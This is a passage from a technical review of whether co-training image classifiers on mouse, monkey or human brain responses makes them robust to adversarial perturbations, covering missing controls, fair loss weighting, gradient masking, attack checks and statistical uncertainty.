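With $\lambda = 1$, the predictor keeps 99% of the neuron's sensitivity to a direction with variance 100, but only 1% for a direction with variance 0.01. It is therefore nearly insensitive to subtle variation, even if the neuron responds to it. A classifier that learns to match the predictor may also become insensitive to this variation, which adversarial perturbations can exploit. The mouse predictor was a CNN, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the effect is probably similar.

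Li and colleagues also computed similarities in a way that gives more weight to neurons the predictor models well. Besides scaling each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio, they multiplied its predicted response by $v_a$, the correlation between the neuron's predicted and recorded responses. A neuron that responds reliably to something too complicated for a small CNN to predict therefore counts for little. This weighting is sensible for removing noise, but it makes the target more like the predictor and less like the whole recorded population.

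The predicted similarities correlate at 0.73 with similarities measured from repeated presentations, and at 0.83 with pixel similarities. These figures suggest that the target resembles the pixels more than the recordings. The comparison is rough, because noise in the measured similarities lowers the correlation with the recordings, and Attias and colleagues trained their own copies of the predictors. Still, it fits the idea that a regularized predictor moves the target toward simple image structure.

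Noise could explain why the raw recordings helped so little in the mouse experiment, but so could a contribution from the predictor. In the monkey experiment, however, recorded responses produced half of the gain without a predictor, so the predictor can't be the only source of the gain there.

### Fitting the same predictor to simulated neurons

The missing control puts simulated responses through every step that the mouse responses went through:

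1. Simulate about 8,000 units responding to the 5,100 photographs that the mice saw.
2. Give each unit as much noise as a real neuron, including variation tied to the recorded pupil and running data. Keep the original schedule of single and repeated showings.
3. Fit the same three-layer predictor with the same regularization, and adjust the simulation until the predictor does about as well as it did on mouse neurons.
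4. Weight the predicted responses in the same way, average the similarity matrices over eight simulated scans, and train the classifier with the same loss.

Shuffled mouse responses can't replace the simulation, because a predictor fitted to them would learn little beyond each neuron's average response. Its output would therefore contain almost no information about the images.

Another advantage of simulated neurons is that the experimenter knows their noise-free responses. One classifier can be trained on those responses and another on the predictor's output. If the second is more robust, the predictor has added robustness that was not in the simulated neurons. This comparison is impossible with real neurons, because averaging over repeats reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

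If targets made from random filters improved robustness, that would suggest that the predictor and some basic image information are enough. If targets from the V1 model described earlier improved it, it would still be unclear whether V1's sensitivity to edges matters. Running both controls would take fewer resources than making a new recording, since neither needs an animal. If the mouse target beat both at matched prediction accuracy, the difference would probably come from the recordings, and the case for a brain-data effect would be much stronger than it is now.

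### Predictors fitted to brain data can be easy to fool

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, tested whether models that predict human fMRI responses well share the brain's robustness, and found that most were fragile. They took 14 networks that other researchers had already trained, kept their weights fixed and fitted a regularized linear readout from each to activity in brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or places. The data came from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times.

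For every small block of brain tissue, they searched for the perturbation that changed the predicted response most:

$$s_i = \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \big|\, g_i(f(x)) - g_i(f(x+\delta)) \,\big| ,$$

where $f$ is the fixed network and $g_i$ is the readout for block $i$. The study comprised nearly two million attacks. Perturbations that people could not see pushed the predictions far from their original values, even outside the normal range in some cases. When the researchers shuffled a perturbation, which keeps its size and statistics, it had little or no effect. Networks with adversarial training gave much more stable predictions.

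All the networks predicted the fMRI responses about equally well, but some were much easier to fool than others. Fitting a readout to brain data evidently doesn't remove the underlying network's weaknesses. Attacks made for one ordinary network also had little effect on the others, which suggests that the weaknesses were specific to each network rather than something they had all learned from the brain.

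The fitting method also affects robustness. McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025), in *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, found that a sparse readout, which uses only a few of the network's features, improved robustness by up to 51% without lowering prediction accuracy. Two targets built from the same recordings can therefore predict them equally well but differ in robustness.

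This makes the predictor a more serious confound, but it doesn't show that the mouse predictor was fragile. Li and colleagues trained a small CNN on mouse neurons, whereas the fMRI studies added readouts to large networks trained for other purposes. A small, heavily regularized network may well be smoother. McNeal and Ratan Murty also assumed that brain responses to the perturbed images would stay the same. That is reasonable for invisible changes, but they didn't test it by showing people the images in a scanner.

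A direct test would compare several versions of the mouse predictor that predict the neurons equally well but differ in how easily a small perturbation changes their output. Researchers would train a classifier on each version's output. If more robust predictors produced more robust classifiers, much of the apparent benefit of brain data would depend on how the experimenters fitted the predictor.

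### Robustness from ordinary auxiliary tasks

Neural co-training is a kind of multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks with shared layers. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra tasks that don't use brain data make networks more robust. They used photographs of indoor scenes and 11 tasks, such as estimating depth, finding edges, labeling every pixel with its object class and reproducing the input image. They trained a network on each of the 110 pairings of a main task with an extra task, then attacked only the main task, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent with a maximum perturbation of 4/255.

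The extra task improved performance under attack in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10.23% on average relative to a network trained on the main task alone. This result complements the pixel experiment because the attack was white-box. The two extra tasks closest to a pixel or V1 target were reproducing the input image, which improved performance under attack by about 18% averaged over the ten main tasks, and finding edges, which improved it by about 10%. Neither requires brain recordings, and reproducing the image doesn't require labels either.

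Mao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, but it covers a different situation. If an attacker has to fool $M$ tasks at once, the relevant gradient is the average of the gradients $r_i$ for the separate tasks. For independent gradients of equal size with an average of zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i \right\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2 ,$$

so the network's vulnerability falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$. With two tasks it would fall by about 29%. The reason is that a perturbation that damages one task does little to the other. In neural co-training, the attacker only wants a wrong class and doesn't care about the predicted brain responses, so this cancellation gives no protection. Any benefit has to come from better shared features, which the derivation doesn't address.

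Later work found the benefit less dependable. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues trained 935 networks on combinations of the same tasks. The benefit persisted under $L_2$ attacks but was unreliable under $L_\infty$ attacks and at budgets above 4/255, the size used in the original single-task experiments. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the larger two-task networks (50 or 152 layers) were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. The choice of added tasks affected robustness more than the number of tasks did.

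They also found that adjusting the task weights seemed to make networks much more robust to projected gradient descent, but the improvement disappeared under stronger attacks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the positive effects of multi-task learning on robustness as "quite well-explored". There has been a lot of research on them, but the findings are less settled than that description suggests.

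Most of this work concerns tasks that produce an output for every pixel, so it doesn't show what share of the gain such targets could produce in image classifiers. *GAT* (2023) comes closer by combining selected extra tasks with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. It reached 56.21% robust accuracy and outperformed eight other adversarial training methods. However, it added the extra tasks to an already strong defense, whereas the brain-data experiments started from ordinary training.

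In theory, there is no obvious reason the extra signal has to be neural. Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, analyzes a simple linear model in which a learner receives both task labels and brain recordings. The value of the recordings depends on how well they align with the task, how noisy they and the labels are, how many there are, and how many underlying dimensions the problem has. Edge maps or depth estimates could do well on all of these, and they are usually less noisy than a neuron's responses.

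A fair auxiliary-task control for the mouse or monkey experiments would include several tasks, because a single poor choice could make brain data seem more useful than it is. Edge detection and image reconstruction are natural candidates for V1. The extra task should share the same layers of the control network that the brain target shares in the brain-trained network. The experimenters should compare the brain target with the best of the ordinary tasks, not with their average.

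## Matching strength, attacks and random seeds

A well-built control can score lower on robustness than a brain target because the experimenter applied the control at the wrong strength, or because the attack worked badly on the brain-trained network. These problems are unrelated to the brain and easy to miss.

### Why equal loss weights are not equal constraints

Giving every target the same loss weight $\alpha$ looks fair. To see why it isn't, suppose the shared layers have a single weight $w$. Near its best value $w_0$, the task loss is roughly a parabola with curvature $h$. The added loss is a parabola with curvature $k$ around a different value, $w_1$:

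$$L = \frac{h}{2}(w-w_0)^2 + \alpha\,\frac{k}{2}(w-w_1)^2 .$$

Training settles partway between the two, after moving a fraction

$$f = \frac{\alpha k}{h + \alpha k}$$

of the distance from $w_0$ to $w_1$. Li and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$ in their main mouse experiments. At that strength, $f$ is 17% if $k$ is a hundredth of $h$, and 95% if $k$ equals $h$. The same $\alpha$ can therefore barely affect a network under one target and dominate its training under another.

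Arbitrary choices can change the curvature. If a change of units doubles all the response values, the squared error of a readout quadruples. In the similarity loss, arctanh turns a target of 0.5 into 0.55 but a target of 0.999 into 3.8. If the network represents a pair of images as unrelated, the second target produces a gradient about seven times as large as the first.

Li and colleagues varied the regularization strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 32 for the mouse target, with two or three seeds per value, and robustness to noise rose steadily with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$ the network was almost indistinguishable from the unregularized one. They don't report varying $\alpha$ for the shuffled or VGG targets, which might have done better at another strength.

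### Three ways to match the strength

To **tune every target separately**, the experimenter tries the same range of strengths for each target, picks the best on validation images and reports results on other images. Tuning can strongly affect a comparison. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and found that fair tuning removed most of the speedups that earlier work had claimed over the standard optimizer.

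Targets with more settings, such as the thresholded pixel target, need more tuning trials. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) handles a similar problem by plotting the expected best result against the number of configurations tried, from 1 to 100. The same plot for brain and control targets would show whether the brain target is better or just easier to tune.

Tuning can also select a setting that scored well by chance. If 12 strengths are equally good and scores from single training runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of the 12 will look about 6.5 points better than average. The experimenter should retrain the chosen setting with new seeds.

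**Matching the size of the gradient.** Here the experimenter measures how hard each loss pushes on the shared weights $\theta$,

$$g = \frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{target}}\|}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}\|},$$

and adjusts $\alpha$ until $g$ is the same for every target. If the control's gradient is a fifth as long as the brain target's, the control gets five times the weight.

This rule works poorly for shuffled targets. Their gradients may be large in every batch but point in different directions, so that they largely cancel over many batches. Measuring both the average length of the batch gradients and the length of their average would reveal this. With a readout, the signal from a shuffled target fades as the readout weights shrink, and the experimenter would have to keep raising $\alpha$ to compensate. Gradient size is more useful for explaining why a control failed than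 for setting its strength.

**Comparing whole curves.** The experimenter trains networks at many strengths and plots accuracy under attack against clean accuracy for each target. Let $R_t(a)$ be the best accuracy under attack that target $t$ reaches while keeping clean accuracy at $a$ or above. The share of gain reproduced then becomes a function of $a$:

$$s(a) = \frac{R_{\text{control}}(a) - R_{\text{none}}}{R_{\text{brain}}(a) - R_{\text{none}}} .$$

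Attias and colleagues make a similar plot, with clean accuracy on one axis and accuracy under attack on the other, each divided by the unregularized network's score. However, they use the plot to find acceptable settings, and two acceptable settings can lie far apart on it.

Curves are the best of the three methods because they don't depend on one choice of strength and they show any loss of clean accuracy. They are also practical to compute. Twelve strengths, three seeds and five targets require 180 networks. Attias and colleagues trained one in about 34 minutes on a single processor, so training all 180 would take about 100 hours.

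### Images, training steps and stopping

All networks should take the same number of classification steps, and all regularized networks should process the same extra images in the matching step. The experimenter can also pass those images through the unregularized network with $\alpha = 0$. The network learns nothing directly from them, but they then affect its batch normalization as they do in the regularized networks. Batch normalization is a common component that rescales features using averages over the images it processes.

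The stopping rule also needs care, because *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that optimizer rankings often change during training. In the mouse experiment, Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate in stages, raised it back to its starting value after the 20th pass through the data, and stopped after 40. Stopping one network at pass 22 and another at pass 40 would compare them at very different learning rates. Training every network for the same fixed number of steps avoids this problem.

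Choosing the stopping point by accuracy under a weak attack is worse, since it can favor networks on which the attack malfunctions. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a popular form of adversarial training. Two networks that differed only in their random seeds scored 28.7% and 24.4% under 10-step projected gradient descent. Under AutoAttack, the first scored 10.4% and the second 20.3%.

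### When gradients mislead the attacker

The first of those networks had masked gradients, meaning that they no longer pointed toward the adversarial examples that existed nearby. Masking is a common reason published defenses fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. In a comparison of targets, masking in just one network is enough to create a false difference.

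Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) show in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* that an ordinary network can mask gradients even when no component is designed to block them. They placed a small, fully differentiable network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the small network for at most one pass through the data. A 50-step gradient attack then lowered accuracy by only a few points, but an attack designed to get around the masking succeeded almost every time.

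Masking can also depend on the loss weight. In the TRADES experiments with batches of 256 images, masking appeared in all ten runs when the robustness term had a weight of 1, in seven at a weight of 3 and in none at a weight of 6. In a sweep over $\alpha$, masking could therefore produce an apparent gain at some strengths but not others. Experimenters should check every training run for masking, not just one per condition.

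### Attacking the networks

AutoAttack is a good starting point. It combines two forms of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, convergence checks and variety, and runs it at several budgets on 1,024 images. Fixed settings are particularly useful here because they keep the experimenter from accidentally tuning the attack harder against the control.

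An attack's strength also depends on the software that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of queries, and scored how close each came to the best result any attack had found. The same gradient attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. A comparison should therefore use the same implementation and number of queries for every network.

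Besides standard attacks, a robustness test needs adaptive attacks, which the experimenter designs for the particular model after asking why existing attacks might fail on it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends them, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) holds that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive evaluation.

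Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much a stronger attack can lower measured robustness. The defense, partly inspired by biological vision, classified about 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 54% with more attack steps, to 33% with perturbations built on a version without the component that masked the gradients, to 27.5% with averaging over the defense's randomness, and to 11% with further adjustments. The perturbations often looked like recognizable objects, which is common in robust networks, even though this network was not robust. A brain-trained network with human-like features therefore still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

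An adaptive attack on a co-trained network could push the features of the matched layer as far as possible from their original values, since the added loss acts on that layer. The attacker could also build perturbations on networks trained with the other targets and other seeds, then test them on the brain-trained network.

Experimenters should test robustness under several norms, because a gain under one may not extend to another. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recommends reporting the worst case and finds a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness in leading models. When comparing targets, it's best to report the result for each norm as well, since the brain target might lead under $L_\infty$ but not under $L_2$.

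When attacks use the same norm, robust accuracy can still be much lower than accuracy under any single attack. If one attack fools the network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but robust accuracy is zero.

### Checking the attack

Several checks can expose a failing attack:

- Many small steps should fool more images than one large step, and doubling the number of steps should make little further difference.
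- Attacks that use gradients should beat those that don't. Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as masked if gradient descent left accuracy at least 8 points higher than Square Attack did.
- A large enough budget should bring accuracy to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one attack left 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel to any value.
- The reported gradient should match the measured slope of the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) tests this by moving each image slightly forward and backward in ten random directions. This detects faulty gradients, but correct ones can still lead an attack nowhere useful.

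In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) offer a more demanding test. For each image, they replace the network's last layer with a new two-class output. They train this output to put points well inside the perturbation budget in one class and points at its edge in the other. This guarantees that an adversarial example exists, so an attack that can't find one is too weak. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test.

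Attacks can also succeed because they exceed the perturbation limit. Zhang and colleagues had a bug in an early version of their evaluation that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program.

The attacks in the mouse experiment were fairly careful by these standards. Li and colleagues tried seven step sizes and up to 200 steps of projected gradient descent, then used the strongest combination. They considered gradient masking unlikely because $L_0$ attacks worked equally well on all their networks. That argument is weak because their text and figure caption are inconsistent about $L_0$, as noted earlier. Attias and colleagues provide better evidence that the gain is real, because they found an advantage for the same target under the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

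### How large the gains are

In the mouse experiment, the median $L_\infty$ perturbation was 0.87 gray steps for the mouse-trained network and 0.64 for the unregularized one, a gain of less than a quarter of a step. Each gray step is 1/255 of the brightness range. For the leading adversarially trained network, the perturbation was 7.4 steps.

At the common attack budget of 8/255, every network in the mouse experiment would probably score close to zero, making the share of gain meaningless. Even at a single gray step, an attack would fool every network on more than half of the images. A useful comparison needs to use budgets below one gray step or compare median perturbations. The experimenter also needs to save the attacked images as decimal numbers, because rounding to whole gray steps would change perturbations this small.

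### The uncertainty of the share

In an invented example, mean accuracy under attack is 20% without a target, 35% with a control and 50% with the brain target. Each condition has five seeds, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across them. The share of gain is $15/30 = 0.50$.

Each mean has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{5} = 1.79$ points. If $D$ is the brain-trained gain, the standard error of the share is approximately

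$$\text{SE}(s) \approx \frac{1.79}{D}\sqrt{1 + s^2 + (1-s)^2} .$$

The three terms under the square root come from the control, the brain-trained network and the unregularized network. With $D = 30$ and $s = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.07. The next table shows the effect of a smaller gain when the share stays at 0.50.

| Brain-trained gain | Standard error of the share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
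| 30 points | 0.07 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 15 points | 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 10 points | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| 5 points | 0.44 | −6.2 to 7.2 |

The intervals come from Fieller's method, which keeps every value of $s$ for which the control's gain minus $s$ times the brain-trained gain is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The interval in the last row is far wider than the share's standard error alone would give, because a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 2.5 is barely distinguishable from zero. Bringing the share's standard error back to 0.07 would take 36 times as many seeds, or 180 per condition.

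An improvement that takes less compute is to reuse the same seeds in every condition, so that the networks start from the same weights and process the classification images in the same order. If this makes their scores correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between conditions falls by about 30%. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. With 1,000 images, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, although part of this cancels when all the networks are tested on the same images.

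### Why seeds can't replace animals

A new seed changes the network's starting weights and the order of its training images, but not the brain data. Li and colleagues trained five networks per condition on a single target averaged over eight scans. Their error bars therefore show how much the result varies between training runs, not how much it would vary with other mice.

Suppose the true gain varies between animals with standard deviation $\tau$, and between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $A$ animals and $S$ seeds for each, the standard error of the average gain is

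$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{A} + \frac{\sigma^2}{A\,S}} ,$$

leaving aside the uncertainty of the baseline. If both standard deviations are 4 points, one animal with five seeds gives 4.4 points, and no number of seeds can bring it below 4. Five animals with one seed each give 2.5, from the same number of networks.

Nobody has measured $\tau$ for robustness in these mice. It may be small, since the similarity matrices were stable across mice and a target from a single scan gave qualitatively similar results to the eight-scan average. But similar matrices can still differ in details that affect robustness. Training separate networks on each animal's data, with several scans of one mouse counted as one animal, would directly test whether the gain appears every time.

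For random controls, experimenters should also draw a new shuffle for each seed, because they can't tell how much the result depends on the shuffle from five networks trained on the same one.

### A checklist for published claims

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation, and the same goes for this shorter one:

1. Did the researchers tune the strength of every target with equal effort, and report clean accuracy alongside robustness?
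2. Did the networks train for the same number of steps, with the same extra images and stopping rule?
3. Did they use strong white-box attacks in several norms, including at least one attack adapted to the model?
4. Did gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones, and did accuracy reach zero at large budgets?
5. How many gray steps is the gain, and how does it compare with adversarial training?
6. Is the brain-trained gain several standard errors above zero, and how wide is the interval around the share?
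7. How many animals supplied the data, and does the gain appear for each of them?
8. Did the researchers draw more than one shuffled or random target?

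## Repeating the controls for monkey IT and human brain scans

Researchers have run most of these controls on V1, where a simple calculation on the pixels performs comparably to recordings. Pixels are a much weaker control for late visual areas such as IT. A white dog in snow and a black dog on a dark sofa differ in almost every pixel, but they probably evoke similar responses in IT because both show a dog. A pixel target would train the network to represent the two pictures as unrelated or even opposite. So if IT responses made a network more robust and pixels didn't, the reason might simply be that IT carries information about objects.

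The rival explanation for late areas is therefore that any semantic teacher would help, meaning any source of targets that reflect what a picture shows. The brain is one, and so is a network trained to recognize objects or to match photographs with captions. Class labels alone are a poor substitute because they identify only the right answer and omit the similarities between classes that a semantic teacher provides, such as a wolf being more like a dog than a truck.

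### Matching monkey IT

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning model and macaque inferior temporal cortex representations*, trained networks to match recordings from macaque IT. They also trained networks to match random Gaussian targets and IT responses shuffled across images. They plotted each network's robustness against its similarity to IT in animals whose recordings they had not used for training, and concluded that alignment with IT makes networks more robust.

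Testing on held-out animals is a strength. A network could match one monkey's recordings partly by learning their noise, but that wouldn't make it more similar to another monkey, so whatever raises the similarity must be common to several animals. It doesn't have to be specific to brains, though, because information about objects would carry over between animals just as well.

The attack in the plot was very weak, with a budget of 1/1020. If that budget caps the change to each pixel, it is a quarter of a gray step and 1/32 of the common budget of 8/255. A gain in robustness against an attack this small may not extend to stronger attacks.

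Later papers repeat the study's conclusion but give little detail about its controls. Shao and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that matching brain activity can substantially improve robustness. They don't give separate scores for the real, shuffled and Gaussian targets, so readers can't calculate what share of the gain each control reproduced. They also don't say whether the targets constrained the networks equally strongly, or whether similarity to IT still predicts robustness among networks trained only on real IT responses.

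### What a pooled correlation can hide

A correlation across all the networks can arise entirely from the difference between conditions. Suppose that 20 networks trained on real responses have an average IT similarity of 0.6 and an average accuracy under attack of 30%, while 20 control networks average 0.4 and 20%. Within each group, similarity has a standard deviation of 0.03 and accuracy one of 3 points, and the two are unrelated. The correlation across all 40 networks is still

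$$r = \frac{0.1 \times 5}{\sqrt{(0.1^2 + 0.03^2)(5^2 + 3^2)}} \approx 0.82 ,$$

where 0.1 and 5 are the distances of each group's averages from the overall averages. The plot would look like 40 pieces of evidence that similarity to IT produces robustness. In fact it would contain one comparison, between real and control targets, and the experimenter could have reported that directly.

A regression can separate the two sources of the correlation:

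$$R = a + b\,x + c\,B .$$

Here $R$ is a network's robustness, $x$ is its similarity to IT, and $B$ is 1 if it trained on real brain responses and 0 if it didn't. The coefficient $c$ estimates how much more robust brain-trained networks are than equally IT-like networks that never used brain data. But shuffled and Gaussian targets probably don't make a network very similar to IT. Without control networks with high $x$, $c$ would depend on extrapolation.

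Networks trained by a semantic teacher could fill that gap. If they matched the brain-trained networks in both similarity to IT and robustness, IT-like features might still cause the robustness, but recordings would not be needed to produce them. If they were equally similar to IT but less robust, that would be evidence for a brain-data effect.

Even a correlation that remains after this analysis may not be causal. In their 2026 follow-up, Shao and colleagues found that robustness correlated almost perfectly with reliance on one band of image detail, but networks trained to rely on that band became less robust.

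### Matching seven regions of the human brain

Shao and colleagues used human fMRI and compared regions from the start of the visual system to its later stages. Their recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people viewed thousands of photographs of everyday scenes in a high-resolution scanner. The main results use one person's responses to 9,841 images, most of them shown three times. The researchers averaged the responses to repeated images, then fit a response predictor for each region on 8,859 images and tested it on the other 982.

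The seven regions were V1, V2, V4, LO, VO, PHC and TO. V1 and V2 respond to local detail, and V4 is an intermediate stage. LO is involved in processing whole shapes, VO responds more strongly to objects, and PHC to scenes. TO lies further forward than LO and is best known for its sensitivity to motion.

The classifier was a ResNet18 with two outputs. One named the object, and the other predicted the region's response from the last layer of features before classification. The loss was

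$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \big\| f_n(z) - g(x) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $z$ holds the classifier's features for image $x$, $f_n$ is the readout and $g$ is the fixed response predictor. The classification images came from 50 ImageNet categories, chosen to resemble the photographs in the scanner experiment.

Networks trained on any of the seven regions were more robust than the controls. V1 and V2 gave similar, relatively small gains. The gains were larger for V4, larger still for LO, VO and PHC, and largest for TO. In the workshop slides *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) report a largest gain of 22% in accuracy, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase.

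The main attack was projected gradient descent under the $L_\infty$ norm. Shao and colleagues found a consistent ordering of regions under four other attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its $L_2$ version, DeepFool (an $L_2$ attack aimed at the nearest class boundary) and AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, masked gradients are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

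The gains also appeared at larger budgets than in the mouse experiment. One supplementary comparison averages accuracy at budgets of 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011, or about 1.8 to 2.8 gray steps, whereas the median perturbation that fooled the mouse-trained network was less than one step. The two experiments used different images and networks, so the difference in budgets doesn't establish that fMRI is the better target.

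The 2024 paper divides accuracy under attack by accuracy on clean images. The 2026 follow-up summarizes the same experiment by the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength, apparently without this division, and this area still rises from V1 to TO. It also shows five training runs per condition, and their results vary little.

The ordering held in two further tests. The first used CIFAR-100, where the gains were smaller. In the second, the researchers froze the trained networks' visual layers and fitted new decoders to caption photographs. When they attacked the captioning systems, those whose visual layers had been trained with data from later brain regions were again more robust. The benefit therefore lies at least partly in the shared features.

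### What the three extra controls rule out

Besides a network without a brain target, the experiment had three controls. One used the outputs of an untrained predictor. The other two used the trained V1 and TO predictors, but gave the classifier the predicted response to a randomly chosen image instead of to the image it was classifying. All three were about as easy to fool as the network without a target, so their share of the gain was close to zero.

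The mismatched targets are weak controls here because a readout can fit them by predicting average responses, leaving the shared features almost unchanged. This would explain why the V1 and TO mismatch networks closely resembled the one trained without a target when the researchers compared the distances between images in each network's feature space.

The network trained on the untrained predictor's outputs had a different feature space from the other controls, so the target had evidently changed the network without making it more robust. This control is the most informative of the three because it shows that an arbitrary but consistent target, computed from each image, was not enough to improve robustness.

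However, an untrained predictor does not test the semantic-teacher explanation, because it has not learned to tell, for example, which pictures contain dogs. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, which examines why networks resemble the brain, recommends comparing untrained networks to find out how much their architecture contributes. The architecture determines properties such as the spatial scales that a layer can represent.

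### The rise from V1 to TO

Comparing one brain region with another is a better control than any of these. The V1 and TO networks used the same loss, images and predictor architecture, and their targets came from the same person. Generic regularization should have helped both about equally, so the difference between them must come from the content of the targets or from how well the scanner and the predictor captured it.

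Data quality is a concern because TO had the cleanest signal. Its noise ceiling, the share of variance in the recordings that reflects the image, averaged 43%.

| Region | Average noise ceiling | Robustness of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 31.1% | Above the controls |
| V2 | 29.9% | Similar to V1 |
| V4 | 31.8% | Above V1 and V2 |
| LO | 29.3% | Above V4 |
| VO | 31.6% | Above LO |
| PHC | 30.0% | Above LO |
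| TO | 43.0% | Highest |

LO had the lowest ceiling but still gave a larger gain than V1, V2 or V4. Signal quality therefore can't explain the whole rise, though it may explain why TO came first. Shao and colleagues raise this possibility because the TO predictor was also more accurate than the others.

A more accurate predictor can influence the classifier more at the same $\alpha$. When a predictor minimizes squared error, its outputs shrink toward the average wherever it can't predict the response. For the best possible predictor, a correlation of $r$ with the recordings means that the outputs have $r$ times the recordings' standard deviation. At $r = 0.6$, the outputs would have twice the standard deviation they have at $r = 0.3$, and so four times as much variance for the classifier to match. The number of outputs also matters, because the loss adds up the errors over all of them, and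 V1 had 1,084. The researchers tuned $\alpha$ to balance the two tasks, but they don't specify whether they did so separately for each region.

They repeated the experiment with three other people. The order of the regions varied, but later regions consistently gave larger gains than early ones. Across the four people, noisy recordings seemed to limit the benefit of late regions more than that of V1 or V2, and early regions did not give larger gains than late ones even when the early regions had a cleaner signal. This is good evidence that early and late regions differ, but weaker evidence that the gains increase steadily through seven stages.

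The source of the V1 result is also uncertain. fMRI is too slow to separate the first wave of activity in V1 from later feedback, so an fMRI target for V1 may include information from higher areas and isn't equivalent to the V1 recordings from mice and monkeys.

A semantic teacher could produce the same early-to-late difference. Later regions carry more information about objects, and that information might help even if it didn't come from a brain. This explanation fits TO's first place less well, because researchers seldom study TO as an object area. But TO does help process three-dimensional shape, and its cleaner signal could also have raised its rank.

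### Networks that were smooth but less shape-biased

Shao and colleagues also asked whether fMRI did more than make the classifier smoother. To compare it with the five weight-decay networks mentioned earlier, they measured smoothness as

$$S = \exp\left(-\max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L(\hat{x}, y)\big\|_2\right) .$$

The maximum is the steepest slope of the loss that an attack could find near image $x$, and a score near 1 means the loss is almost flat. If $G$ is the true maximum slope in the neighborhood, a perturbation $\delta$ can raise the loss by at most $G\|\delta\|_2$. Smoothness therefore limits the damage from small attacks, and increasing weight decay made the networks both smoother and more robust. The five networks covered a range of smoothness comparable to that of the fMRI-trained networks.

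To test whether the networks relied on shape or texture, the researchers made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a llama with the surface of broccoli. They counted how often each network named the shape, leaving out answers that matched neither object. The controls mostly named the texture. The fMRI-trained networks named the shape more often, especially those trained on later regions, although networks trained on V2 did so less than those trained on V1. Strong weight decay also made networks name the shape more often, but not as often as training on late brain regions did.

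So weight decay doesn't reproduce everything that fMRI targets do. But it is a control for generic regularization and contains no object information, so the result can't show that the preference for shape had to come from a brain. The researchers also don't calculate how much of the gain against white-box attacks weight decay reproduced. Comparing the two groups of existing networks at equal clean accuracy would answer that.

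### How much of the teacher was a brain?

The response predictors were ResNet18 networks with the last layer resized to give one output per response dimension. The 2024 paper doesn't specify whether the predictors started from random weights or from weights already trained on photographs. Shao and colleagues mention in the 2026 follow-up that the classifiers started from pretrained weights.

Whether the predictors were pretrained matters because 8,859 images are few for a network with about 11 million weights. Pretraining would be a sensible choice, but the predictor would then have learned about objects from labeled photographs before it was trained on any brain data, and the classifier would be learning partly from an object-recognition network. That can't be the whole explanation, since V1 and TO predictors with the same starting weights would have had the same advantage. It could still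 account for part of the gain in every region.

The shared architecture makes the training even more like ordinary teaching between networks. A standard ResNet18 has 512 features before its last layer, so all 1,084 outputs of the V1 predictor are weighted sums of the same 512 numbers. The classifier also has 512 features at the matched layer, so it could bring the neural loss to zero by copying the predictor's features, including any that came from pretraining.

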